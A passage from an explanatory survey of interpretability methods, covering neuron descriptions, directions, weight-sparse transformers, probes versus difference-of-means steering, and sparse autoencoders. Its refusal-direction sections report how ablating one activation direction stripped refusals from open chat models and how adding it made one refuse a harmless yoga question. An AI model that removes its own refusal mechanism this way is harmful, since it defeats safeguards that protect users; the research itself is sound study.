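Even methods designed to cover the full range of activations leave much unexplained. For ResNet-50, Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums of concepts predicted activations with an average correlation of 0.38, twice that of the best earlier method they tested. They also replaced each neuron's real activations with the predicted ones and measured how well this preserved the network's performance. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than using the neuron's average activation, the score was 0.07. Better descriptions, or a better model for predicting activations from them, might raise the score. But Oikarinen and Weng suspect that much of the difficulty arises because many neurons have no simple description.

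### Do people find directions easier to interpret?

If a neuron mixes several features, a direction that isolates one of them should be easier to recognise than the neuron. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues tested this in *Local vs Distributed Representations* (2024) with 560 participants, of whom 393 passed the attention checks and other requirements. They chose 80 neurons from across ResNet-50. For each neuron, they took the 300 images that activated it most, decomposed the layer's activations on those images into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

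Each participant worked with either neurons or directions. They saw nine images that strongly activated the neuron or direction and nine that barely activated it, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first group. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time.

| Experiment | Neurons | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Weakly activating photographs chosen to show similar subjects | 76.2% | 85.1% |
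| Photographs combined with synthetic images | 74.1% | 80.0% |

Directions did better in all three experiments, although the first difference was only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). In the first experiment, if all the weakly activating images showed monkeys, a participant could reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the neuron detects. The second experiment matched the images by subject to address this, but that removed only some of these shortcuts.

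The advantage of directions grew in deeper layers. Removing a direction also reduced the network's score for its answer more than removing a neuron did, except in the earliest group of layers. This is less surprising, since a direction can involve every neuron in a layer.

These experiments support looking beyond single neurons, but they don't show that neurons are meaningless, as participants did far better than chance with them. They also don't show that people understood the directions. Colin and colleagues describe their measure as a loose proxy for interpretability, because people can group images correctly without being able to explain what the images have in common. Each direction was also only one of ten, so it may be easier to recognise because it leaves out part of what activates the neuron.

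An automated comparison in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues, 2023) gave a similar result. It scored neurons and directions by how similar the images that activated them most were to each other. Directions found by clustering the activations scored higher than neurons. The comparison covered only an early layer, because the similarity measure agreed better with human judgements there.

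### Training a network to have clearer neurons

Another option is to change the network so that its neurons are easier to interpret. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with a dense network and gradually kept fewer weights, until only about one in 1,000 was nonzero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only about one in four activations to be nonzero at each location in the network.

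With so few connections, a neuron can read from and write to only a few residual coordinates, which makes it harder to spread a concept over many coordinates. The constraint also gives the residual stream a privileged basis that an ordinary transformer lacks, because rotating the stream would make the sparse weight matrices dense and break the limit on connections.

Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with the rest of the network fixed at its average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same pretraining loss. Removing a circuit and leaving everything else intact severely damaged performance on its task.

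The quotation-mark circuit is small enough to describe in full. An early MLP block computes one signal that marks an opening quotation mark and another whose sign gives the mark's type. Later, an attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the position where the string has to close. Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. Correct predictions like this about unfamiliar inputs are stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible label for a neuron.

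Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. For a fixed total number of parameters, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its next-token predictions worse. Larger sparse models offer a better trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters and think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. In the sparse models, some concepts were still spread across several neurons that also did other things. A year later, Barez and colleagues still list the scaling limit and the extra computation as obstacles.

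A finding about a sparse model's neurons doesn't necessarily apply to a dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small learned modules that translate activations between the two. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other type of quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on when a line of code should end in a colon. These results are preliminary, and the translation adds a learned component that ordinary neuron analysis doesn't need.

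### What a neuron-level finding supports

The main advantage of analysing neurons is that the network already defines them, so another researcher with the same weights can find the same unit, record the same activations and repeat the same ablation without training anything. A learned set of directions, by contrast, may depend on the data and settings used to find it, and it usually reconstructs the activations imperfectly. The description of a neuron still depends on the dataset and on whoever wrote it.

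If the description predicts the neuron's activations well on random held-out inputs from several datasets, that supports a claim about what the neuron responds to. If ablating or amplifying the neuron also changes the relevant behaviour, that supports a claim about its effect in the contexts tested. Neither result shows that the network stores the concept only in that neuron, or that the neuron responds to nothing else.

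Failing to find a neuron for a concept supports a much weaker conclusion than finding one. *Network Dissection* can't recognise a concept that is missing from its list, and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) notes that the method relies on interpretable units emerging during training. A network may also divide a concept more finely than the researcher does. Feucht and Bau say that a small model might have one neuron for text in capitals, while a larger one might have separate neurons for acronyms, constants in Python code and shouting. None of those three would be a good detector of capitals in general.

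Rotating the AlexNet layer removed 80% of its concept detectors without losing any information. Failing to find a neuron for a concept is therefore not evidence that the layer lacks the concept.

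## Finding a linear direction and using it to read or to edit

When no single neuron tracks a concept, researchers usually look next for a direction at the same site. They can read the concept by projecting an activation onto the direction, or change the model's behaviour by adding a multiple of the direction to the activation, which is called steering. Different methods produce different vectors, and the best vector for reading a concept often works badly for steering.

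### Three supervised methods

All three methods start from activations h at one site, on inputs with the concept (class 1) and without it (class 0). The simplest is the difference of class means:

Δμ = μ₁ − μ₀

This assumes that only the concept differs on average between the two sets of inputs. It also ignores how widely the activations vary within each set.

A logistic-regression probe instead models the probability that the concept is present:

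P(concept | h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Training chooses the weights w and the offset b that make the correct labels most probable, usually with a penalty on large weights. The probe models the log-odds of the concept as a linear function of the activation. Let Σ be the within-class covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies among inputs of the same class and which coordinates vary together. If both classes are Gaussian with the same Σ and their means differ by Δμ, then w points along Σ⁻¹Δμ, as Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*. A language model's activations often have more dimensions than the researcher has examples, so many different probes can separate the training data perfectly, and the penalty determines which one training finds.

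The third method needs matched pairs of inputs, such as "The film was wonderful" and "The film was terrible". For each pair, the researcher computes the difference dᵢ between the two activations. The first principal component of these differences is the unit vector v that maximises the sum over all pairs of

(v·(dᵢ − d̄))²

where d̄ is the average difference. Pairing cancels whatever the two inputs share. The method still assumes that the concept is the main source of variation among the differences, and subtracting d̄ can undermine this. Suppose two pairs have the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their average is (3, 0), which is also the difference of class means. Subtracting it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so the first principal component is (0, 1), which is perpendicular to the shift that both pairs share. Without the subtraction, the answer is (1, 0).

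Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tried both versions and averaging in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. All three methods gave good control over refusals of harmful requests in a Qwen model, but in Llama 3.1 8B only averaging and the version without the subtraction did.

The difference of means and the probe find the same direction when activations within each class vary equally in every direction, but not when coordinates share noise. Suppose h = (c + n, n), where c is 1 if the concept is present and 0 otherwise, and n is noise. The difference of means is (1, 0), and projecting onto it gives c + n. A probe can learn (1, −1), which gives exactly c, even though the second coordinate alone contains no information about the concept. *Interpreting Encoding and Decoding Models* (2018) describes the same effect in brain imaging, where a decoder can give a large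 weight to an uninformative part of the scan because that part cancels noise elsewhere. A large probe weight is therefore not evidence that a coordinate carries the concept.

Neuroscientists call the probe's vector a filter and the difference of means a pattern, a distinction that *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) credits to Haufe and co-authors. Multiplying a filter by the covariance of all the activations turns it into the pattern. In the noise example, this turns (1, −1) into a multiple of (1, 0). *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) checked this on 150 probes. The converted vectors had a median cosine similarity of 0.99 to the differences of means (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). The raw probe weights had a median similarity of only 0.30 in one model and 0.23 in the other,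 and they varied more with the choice of training questions.

### Reading and writing use different vectors

Noise is not the only reason for the difference. As the earlier example with cats and happiness showed, features that overlap also need separate reading vectors. To see what this means for editing, suppose a network writes "cat" along (1, 0) and "happy" along (0.6, 0.8). A text with 2 units of cat and 1 of happy produces the activation

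2 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.6, 0.8)

Suppose a network represents "cat" with the writing vector (1, 0) and "happy" with (0.6, 0.8). An activation containing 2 units of cat and 1 unit of happy is then (2.6, 0.8). Projecting this activation onto the cat writing vector gives 2.6 instead of 2, because the happy vector also points partly in that direction. The correct reading vectors are (1, −0.75) for cat and (0, 1.25) for happy, which give 2 and 1. Each has a dot product of 1 with its own writing vector and 0 with the other. When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, no set of reading vectors can do this exactly for all of them.

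The table shows what happens to both concepts when a researcher edits this activation in different ways.

| Edit | New activation | Cat | Happy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2.6, 0.8) | 2 | 1 |
| Add the cat writing vector | (3.6, 0.8) | 3 | 1 |
| Add the cat reading vector | (3.6, 0.05) | 3.56 | 0.06 |
| Subtract 2 × the cat writing vector | (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the projection onto the cat writing vector | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |

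Adding the reading vector makes the text more about cats but removes nearly all the happiness. The last row shows a problem with a common form of ablation, which uses one vector both to measure the concept and to remove it. Here the ablation measures 2.6 units of cat when there are only 2, so it removes too much.

Sadeghi and Becker tested whether this matters in three language models with between 8 and 12 billion parameters. They computed a series of directions proportional to

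(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where I is the identity matrix. A small λ gives something close to the probe, and a large λ gives the difference of means. They adjusted the steering strength so that every direction disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for reading was never the best for steering. The best reading directions gave a random example with the concept a higher score than a random example without it 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the difference of means. For truthfulness, the best reading directions had only 21–64% of the steering effect of the difference of means. For sentiment, the two steered about equally well, and a direction between them steered 27–56% better. That gain disappeared in two of the three models when the steering texts matched the texts used to find the direction. The difference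 of means is a sensible first choice for steering, but not always the best.

### The refusal direction in 2024

The best-known steering result concerns refusal. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) studied 13 open models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The result is now dated, because the experiments used chat models from 2024 or earlier and later work has complicated its conclusion.

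To find the direction, they ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream at every layer, at the fixed tokens that a chat template places after the instruction. For each layer and position, they computed the difference between the mean activations on the two sets. They then tested these candidate directions on separate prompts and kept the one that best removed refusals when ablated and caused them when added, while changing little else. So they chose the vector r for its effect on behaviour rather than for how well it separated the two sets of prompts.

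To add the direction, they replaced each activation x at the layer where they had found r with

x′ = x + r

The models then refused harmless requests. Asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that the information could be dangerous. To ablate the direction, they scaled r to unit length, giving r̂, and removed the projection onto it at every layer and token position:

x′ = x − r̂(r̂·x)

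This largely stopped the models from refusing 100 harmful instructions, almost all of which they had refused before.

Arditi and colleagues call this an existence proof and say their method of finding the direction is probably not the best one. They also warn that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal, which is plausible because they found it by comparing harmful prompts with harmless ones. *Minionese* (2026) reports that Zhao and co-authors later separated the two, finding a harmfulness direction at the instruction's tokens and a refusal direction at the tokens after it. Some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the model still represented the request as harmful.

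### Is refusal one direction or several?

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, used gradient descent to search for refusal directions, optimising a vector so that adding it caused refusals and ablating it removed them without changing answers to harmless prompts. They found cones of such vectors, each containing every combination of a few perpendicular vectors with non-negative weights. The cones had up to five dimensions, although more of the vectors worked poorly as the dimension rose.

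Perpendicular vectors can still affect each other, because the later layers are nonlinear. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, a second, perpendicular direction also became weaker in later layers. They then searched for directions that did not affect each other, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four or more of these together removed more refusals than ablating the difference-of-means direction.

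In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, incomplete questions and requests beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Adding almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything, and the choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusals. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism, because the refusal rates were too high to show much difference between the directions.

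The ablations in the same study are more informative. Ablating the direction for one category usually reversed fewer than 20% of the refusals in a mixed set of harmful prompts, while ablating a direction computed from all 11 categories reversed 70–87%. Joad and colleagues conclude that the categories share a core but each also has its own components.

Wang and colleagues tested how many directions are needed to control refusal. One direction was enough for refusals of harmful requests, and several quite different ones worked. When the model refused because it had been instructed to refuse everything, even five directions together did not give reliable control. Ablating them had little effect in Llama and damaged the text in Qwen. Some of the difference between the two kinds of refusal may come from the method, because the first set of directions came from comparing harmful with harmless prompts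 and the second from comparing refusing with compliant answers. A separate study, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), found that activations also varied along more dimensions for harmless requests that a model wrongly refused than for harmful requests.

The number of directions may also depend on training. In a small OLMo model, *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) traced the concentration of refusal in a few directions to training examples that began in the same few ways. Training on more varied openings could spread refusal over more directions and make it harder to ablate.

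"Refusal is a single direction" is therefore true in the sense that one vector can switch refusals of harmful requests on and off in the models researchers have tested. But other vectors can do this too, and no single vector covers every kind of refusal.

### Reasons to expect linear codes

Concepts might lie along directions because directions are easy for a network to compute with. Each block of a transformer begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so it can project onto any direction in one step, whereas reading a concept encoded nonlinearly takes extra steps. The blocks' outputs are also added together, so a network can combine concepts by adding vectors.

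Training can favour linear codes too. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, analysed networks that learn about objects with two shapes and two colours. They found the direction that separates the shapes among red objects and the one that does so among blue objects, and measured the cosine similarity α between them. If α is 1, one direction works for both colours. For a two-layer network without nonlinearities, they proved that training ends with

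α = (1 − s) / (1 + s), where s = √(ν_x ν_y)

Here ν_x measures how strongly the inputs vary with the XOR of shape and colour, relative to shape alone, and ν_y measures the same for the training targets. If ν_x is 0.25 and ν_y is 0.04, s is 0.1 and α is about 0.82. Perfect alignment requires ν_x or ν_y to be zero. Alignment in a trained deep image network also levelled off well below 1, which suggests we should expect directions to be approximate.

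### The weak and strong forms of the hypothesis

The weak form of the linear representation hypothesis is that networks represent some features, perhaps many, as directions, while the strong form is that they represent all or nearly all features this way. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, drew this distinction in 2024, accepting the weak form but doubting the strong one.

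Smith objects that finding many linear features does not rule out nonlinear ones, especially when most of the field's tools look for linear features. Smith also borrows an argument from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A chess program might store the position of every piece, but a second copy of the board would not help it choose a move. At some point the program has to act on what it has stored, so it may move its knights correctly through many small circuits and heuristics, with no variable that represents the rule for knights.

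One reply was that the strong form of the hypothesis might be true even if many of the directions meant nothing to people, and that current methods could not distinguish this case from one where the hypothesis is false. Smith answered that a structure with a clear function that did not break down into separate directions would count against it, and cited evidence such as the circle that language models use to represent days of the week. Defining "feature" more loosely could save the hypothesis, but it would then rule out much less.

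Another reply gave a reason to expect directions only in some places. If a layer has to combine concepts freely and also make a yes-or-no decision about one of them, a flat decision boundary gives that concept a single direction, perpendicular to the boundary. Concepts that the network combines but never makes such decisions about could occupy larger subspaces.

The researcher who made the first of these replies had also found, with collaborators, that many concepts did not steer well, and took this as weak evidence that those concepts were not linear. But a direction can read a concept accurately and still steer it badly, so poor steering is better evidence about editing than about reading. Smith later regretted not saying outright that the strong form was wrong. The curved codes researchers have found are evidence against its simplest version, in which every feature has its own direction.

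### How directions fail

A direction may mix the intended concept with a correlated one. In the earlier example, suppose texts about cats are on average half a unit happier than other texts. The difference of means is then (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.3, 0.4). If happiness also varies within each class, a probe can learn to ignore it and recover (1, −0.75).

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports a case like this in Qwen3-1.7B. A probe for replies in which the model declined to answer because it didn't know picked out their opening words. The difference of means also picked up the topic of the question and whether it concerned current information. But the probe is not always the safer choice. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* reports steadily better results from moving from the probe towards the difference of means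 on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs whose backgrounds are correlated with the type of bird. Inputs that have one concept without the other, such as sad texts about cats, reveal the problem, as they do for the labels "honesty" and "formality".

Other directions predict a concept but do not steer. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, show that the effect of a small push along a direction is the product of three factors:

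- Capacity is how much the push changes the model's output at all.
- Responsiveness is highest when the model already gives words for the concept some probability, but not nearly all of it.
- Alignment is how far the change in output favours those words over others.

In tests on four models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Low alignment could make the concept less likely. The factors also depend on the token where the push happens. In the prompt "Box A is blue. Box B is green. Box A's color is", a push towards "green" changed the output more at the last token than at an earlier token. But alignment was 0.88 at the word "green" and 0.14 at the last token, and the push at the word "green" raised the probability of "green" 3.2 times as much.

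Probes had less capacity than differences of means. When Shafran and Geva restricted the probes to directions that strongly affected the output, median steering scores rose by 17–118%, depending on the model, while median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

A researcher who checks only the probe's score can easily miss this failure. *RAPTOR* (2026) describes steering that almost always pushed a probe's predicted probability close to 0 or 1, but notes that this does not guarantee good text. A better test is to measure the model's behaviour and compare the direction with a random one that has the same side effects. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "unknown" on questions where the models' wrong answers were inconsistent. This made the models decline to answer 18 to 44 percentage points more often, while random directions raised the rate by 1 to 9 points.

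Finally, a direction may work on the data used to find it and fail on new data. Yang and colleagues give an approximate formula for the error when a difference of means from red objects classifies the shapes of blue ones:

error ≈ Φ(−α‖u‖ / 2σ)

Here ‖u‖ is the distance between the two shape means among blue objects, σ is the spread of the blue scores and Φ is the normal cumulative distribution. If ‖u‖/2σ is 2, the error is about 2% when α is 1, 16% when α is 0.5 and 50% when α is 0. Finding the direction separately in each context and comparing the results would reveal this problem, whereas testing on more red objects would not. Choosing a site before a nonlinearity can also help, because Yang and colleagues found that α is higher there than after it.

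Steering directions can also transfer poorly between texts. Shafran and Geva computed the best direction for promoting a concept in one text and tried it in another, where it had at most 40% of the alignment of that text's own best direction.

Moving a direction from one model to another requires a map between their activation spaces. Writing vectors need the map from the first model to the second, and reading vectors need the transpose of the map from the second to the first. When Sadeghi and Becker transferred directions this way, the probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. The differences of means kept 44–93% of the steering effect and did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons.

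## Why sparse autoencoders are partly linear and partly nonlinear

Methods for finding a single direction start from a concept the researcher has chosen, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns thousands of directions without being given a concept. An SAE's decoder is linear but its encoder is not, so the common practice of treating its latents as linear features is only half right. A claim about a latent can therefore concern either a linear direction or a nonlinear function.

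### The equations

Let h be an activation vector with n entries and z a list of m latent values, where m is much larger than n. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write the SAE as

z = σ(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder computes z from h, and the decoder turns z into ĥ, a reconstruction of h. Before the nonlinearity σ, each latent has a reading equal to the projection of h onto the latent's row of W_enc, plus an offset. This row is the latent's reading direction. The latent's column of W_dec is its decoder direction, or writing direction.

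Training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + S(z)

over a large set of activations, where S is a penalty that keeps most latents at zero. Three common designs differ in σ and S:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative readings to zero. Its penalty is a constant λ times the sum of the latent values, known as an L1 penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE keeps a reading if it exceeds a threshold learned for that latent, and otherwise sets it to zero. Its penalty is λ times the number of nonzero latents.
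- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest readings and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.

The L1 penalty shrinks large latent values as well as small ones, so the SAE understates how strongly features are present. The other two designs cause less shrinkage. Even so, Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from Gemma Scope, a public set of JumpReLU SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, were about 10% shorter than the original activations. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) fixes the length of every decoder column at 1. Otherwise the SAE could reduce an L1 penalty by shrinking its latents and lengthening the columns to compensate.

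The decoder is linear apart from a constant offset. If latent 7 rises by 2, the reconstruction changes by twice column 7 of the decoder matrix, regardless of the other latents' values. The encoder is nonlinear, so encoding the sum of two activations generally doesn't give the sum of their latent values. Adding the activations can push a latent's pre-activation across a threshold or change which pre-activations are the largest.

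### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network stores three features in two dimensions along the unit vectors

d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), d₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

These are 120 degrees apart, and any two have a dot product of −0.5. If the features have non-negative values f₁, f₂ and f₃, the activation is

h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃

The features are stored linearly, so any nonlinearity must come from how we read them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement to show what a ReLU adds to a linear reading. If the SAE uses these three vectors in both its encoder and its decoder, with no offsets, the linear reading for latent 1 is f₁ − 0.5f₂ − 0.5f₃, and the other two follow the same pattern.

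| Features | Linear readings | ReLU latents | TopK latents, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 for one of the two (a tie) |
| 1, 0.8, 0 | 0.6, 0.3, −0.9 | 0.6, 0.3, 0 | 0.6, 0, 0 |
| 0, 0.3, 0 | −0.15, 0.3, −0.15 | 0, 0.3, 0 | 0, 0.3, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only feature 1 is on, the linear readings give the two absent features a value of −0.5. ReLU removes this interference and recovers all three values exactly, however strong the feature is. When features 1 and 2 are both on, ReLU leaves the right latents active but gives each only half its true value. When all three features are equally strong, their contributions cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when no feature is present, so no decoder can tell the two cases apart.

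The third and fourth rows show how TopK differs from ReLU. The reading for latent 2 is 0.3 in both rows, but TopK sets the latent to 0 in one and 0.3 in the other. This is because a TopK latent's value depends on the other latents' readings as well as its own, while a ReLU latent's value depends only on its own reading.

Shi and colleagues work through a smaller case in which ReLU improves the estimate of a feature's value but doesn't help detect whether the feature is present. Two features share one dimension, h = f₁ − f₂, and each is independently 1 (present) with probability p and 0 (absent) otherwise. ReLU(h) equals f₁ except when both features are present. If p is 1%, ReLU(h) explains 99% of the variance in f₁, while the best linear prediction explains 50% at any p. But the linear probe "h is above 0.5" detects feature 1 with exactly the same errors as ReLU.

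### How much room linear recovery needs

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, by Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, makes this difference precise. Suppose a network stores m features linearly and at most k are active at once. The number of dimensions it needs depends on how we recover them:

- If recovery can be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) dimensions are enough. This is a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of recovering sparse signals from few measurements. One method considers every list of feature values that would produce h and chooses the one with the smallest total absolute value.
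- If recovery must use one fixed projection per feature, k² log m dimensions are enough up to a constant, and at least about (k²/log k) log(m/k) are necessary.

Doubling the number of active features, k, therefore roughly doubles the number of dimensions needed for nonlinear recovery and nearly quadruples the number needed for linear recovery. For a fixed k, the number of features a network can store still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in both cases.

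The square comes from the worst case of interference, in which the contributions from all the other active features have the same sign. To keep their total below an error ε, each must be below about ε/k. Randomly chosen unit vectors in n dimensions typically have dot products of around 1/√n, so n must grow as k². The factor log m comes from requiring every pair of features to stay within this limit.

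It is harder to prove that no cleverer arrangement avoids this. The proof uses a table of the dot products between every reading vector and every writing vector. The table needs values close to 1 on the diagonal and small values elsewhere, but its rank is at most n. If the rank is too low, some entries off the diagonal must be large. The proof applies this fact to many subsets of the features to find one feature whose reading picks up interference of the same sign from k others.

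The worst case may be rare in practice. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, fixes the set of active features and draws the feature directions at random. The interference terms then have random signs and largely cancel, so their total grows with √k instead of k, and about k log m dimensions are enough with high probability. The k² result applies when every possible combination must be read correctly. A linear reading could work on nearly all ordinary text and fail on unusual combinations. Vompa's example is "Christmas in July", where the network can't rely on the usual link between Christmas and December.

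### What this means for ReLU and TopK latents

An SAE latent adds an offset and a nonlinearity to its projection. For features that are either present or absent, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* proves that these additions barely improve the scaling, as long as the nonlinearity acts on each projection separately and never decreases as the projection increases. If a latent is positive exactly when a feature is present, then every input with the feature has a higher projection than every input without it. A linear probe that applies a threshold to the projection therefore detects the feature equally well.

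ReLU and JumpReLU both satisfy these conditions, so a linear probe can detect any feature that a single latent of either kind can detect at the same site. The SAE can still be useful because it finds the directions without labels and sets most of the interference to zero.

TopK needs separate treatment because its cutoff depends on all the readings. Vompa places TopK SAEs in the linear regime and cites the k² paper, but that paper's proof doesn't cover them. The earlier example with cats and happiness shows why, if we assume that the SAE reads with the same vectors that the network writes along, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). A text with 1 unit of happy and no cat has a cat reading of 0.6, while a text with 0.5 units of cat and no happy has one of 0.5. No threshold on the cat reading can pick out only the cat text, because the happy text scores higher. A TopK SAE with k = 1 gets both right, because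 the happy reading is larger than the cat reading on the happy text (1 versus 0.6) and smaller on the cat text (0.3 versus 0.5).

TopK still does not achieve what compressed sensing can, because it chooses which readings to keep but does not correct them. With three directions at 120 degrees and features 1 and 2 on, a TopK SAE with k = 2 returns 0.5 for each of the two features, the same wrong values as ReLU.

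### The gap between an encoder and the best sparse code

An older method, sparse coding, does correct them. Like an SAE, it uses a dictionary of directions, but it solves an optimisation problem for each activation to find the sparse list of values that best reconstructs it. An SAE replaces that search with a single pass through its encoder, which loses some accuracy. O'Neill and colleagues call this loss the amortisation gap, because the SAE amortises the search, spreading its computation over a training run.

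In the three-direction example, if at most two features are active, subtracting the smallest of the three readings from each reading and dividing the results by 1.5 gives the correct values. The readings 0.5, 0.5 and −1 become 1, 1 and 0, and the readings 0.6, 0.3 and −0.9 become 1, 0.8 and 0. This rule is nonlinear because the direction with the smallest reading changes from one activation to another.

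O'Neill and colleagues prove that an encoder made of one linear map and a ReLU can't match this. Latent 1 must equal 1 when feature 1 is on alone, 0 when feature 2 is on alone, and 1 when both are on. Because the map is linear, its reading for both features is the sum of the two separate readings, so the reading for feature 2 alone has to be exactly 0. An interference of −0.5 would make latent 1 equal 0.5 when both are on. The same is true of every pair, so each feature would need a reading vector perpendicular to all the other features' writing vectors, which is impossible when there are more features than dimensions.

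The theorem concerns exact recovery of every sparse combination, so it is compatible with earlier proofs that ReLU encoders recover most combinations drawn from a suitable random distribution. To measure the gap in less extreme conditions, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with 3 active at a time. When each method had to learn both the dictionary and the latent values, the correlation between the learned and true values was over 10% higher for sparse coding than for the SAE.

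O'Neill and colleagues also trained three dictionaries on GPT-2's residual stream at layer 9 and used GPT-4o to write and test explanations of 500 latents from each. The median F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.6 for an ordinary SAE and 0.83 for an SAE with a small MLP as its encoder. Sparse coding also scored about 0.6, so better inference alone may not explain the MLP's advantage, though they say their version of sparse coding was poorly optimised.

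A stronger encoder makes claims about the level of representation harder to check. Researchers originally kept the encoder simple because a powerful one might extract features that the transformer doesn't use. O'Neill and colleagues consider a simple encoder too restrictive, since a transformer layer's activations come from many rounds of nonlinear computation. But with an MLP encoder, a latent's value is the output of a nonlinear probe, so researchers can no longer check it by looking at one projection.

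The gap also seems to explain little of the error in some current SAEs. Engels and colleagues kept the Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and replaced the encoder with a search for better latent values on each activation. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5%.

### Each design assumes a different geometry

An encoder can also fail because its nonlinearity doesn't suit the shape of the data. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes the nonlinearity as a projection, in a different sense from the one used so far. The nonlinearity replaces the list of readings with the nearest list in a permitted set. ReLU permits lists with no negative entries. TopK also requires that at most k entries be nonzero. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a similar step that switches each latent on or off.

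The permitted set determines where in activation space a latent can be active. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can match a concept only if such a boundary separates the concept from everything else. A TopK latent is active wherever its reading is among the k largest. This region is shaped roughly like a set of pyramids with their tips at the origin, which suits concepts that differ in angle. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every activation, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

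Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. In two dimensions, they placed some clusters so that no straight line could separate them from the others. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a line could separate, but never scored above 0.5 for one that a line could not. TopK had difficulty with both clusters.

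A second test used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, with 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions of variation. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU did better because they could use more latents for clusters with more dimensions.

Hindupur and colleagues then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures an activation's distance from a set of learned points instead of projecting it onto directions. It scored 1 on both clusters in the two-dimensional test. They don't present it as the best design in general, since it assumes that concepts are separated by distance and can split them too finely. The test also favoured it because each point belonged to exactly one cluster, whereas features in superposition add together, and a text can be both happy and about cats. The experiments do show that an SAE can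 miss a concept because of its design, so the absence of a latent is weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. An SAE also tends to break concepts that lie on curves into pieces.

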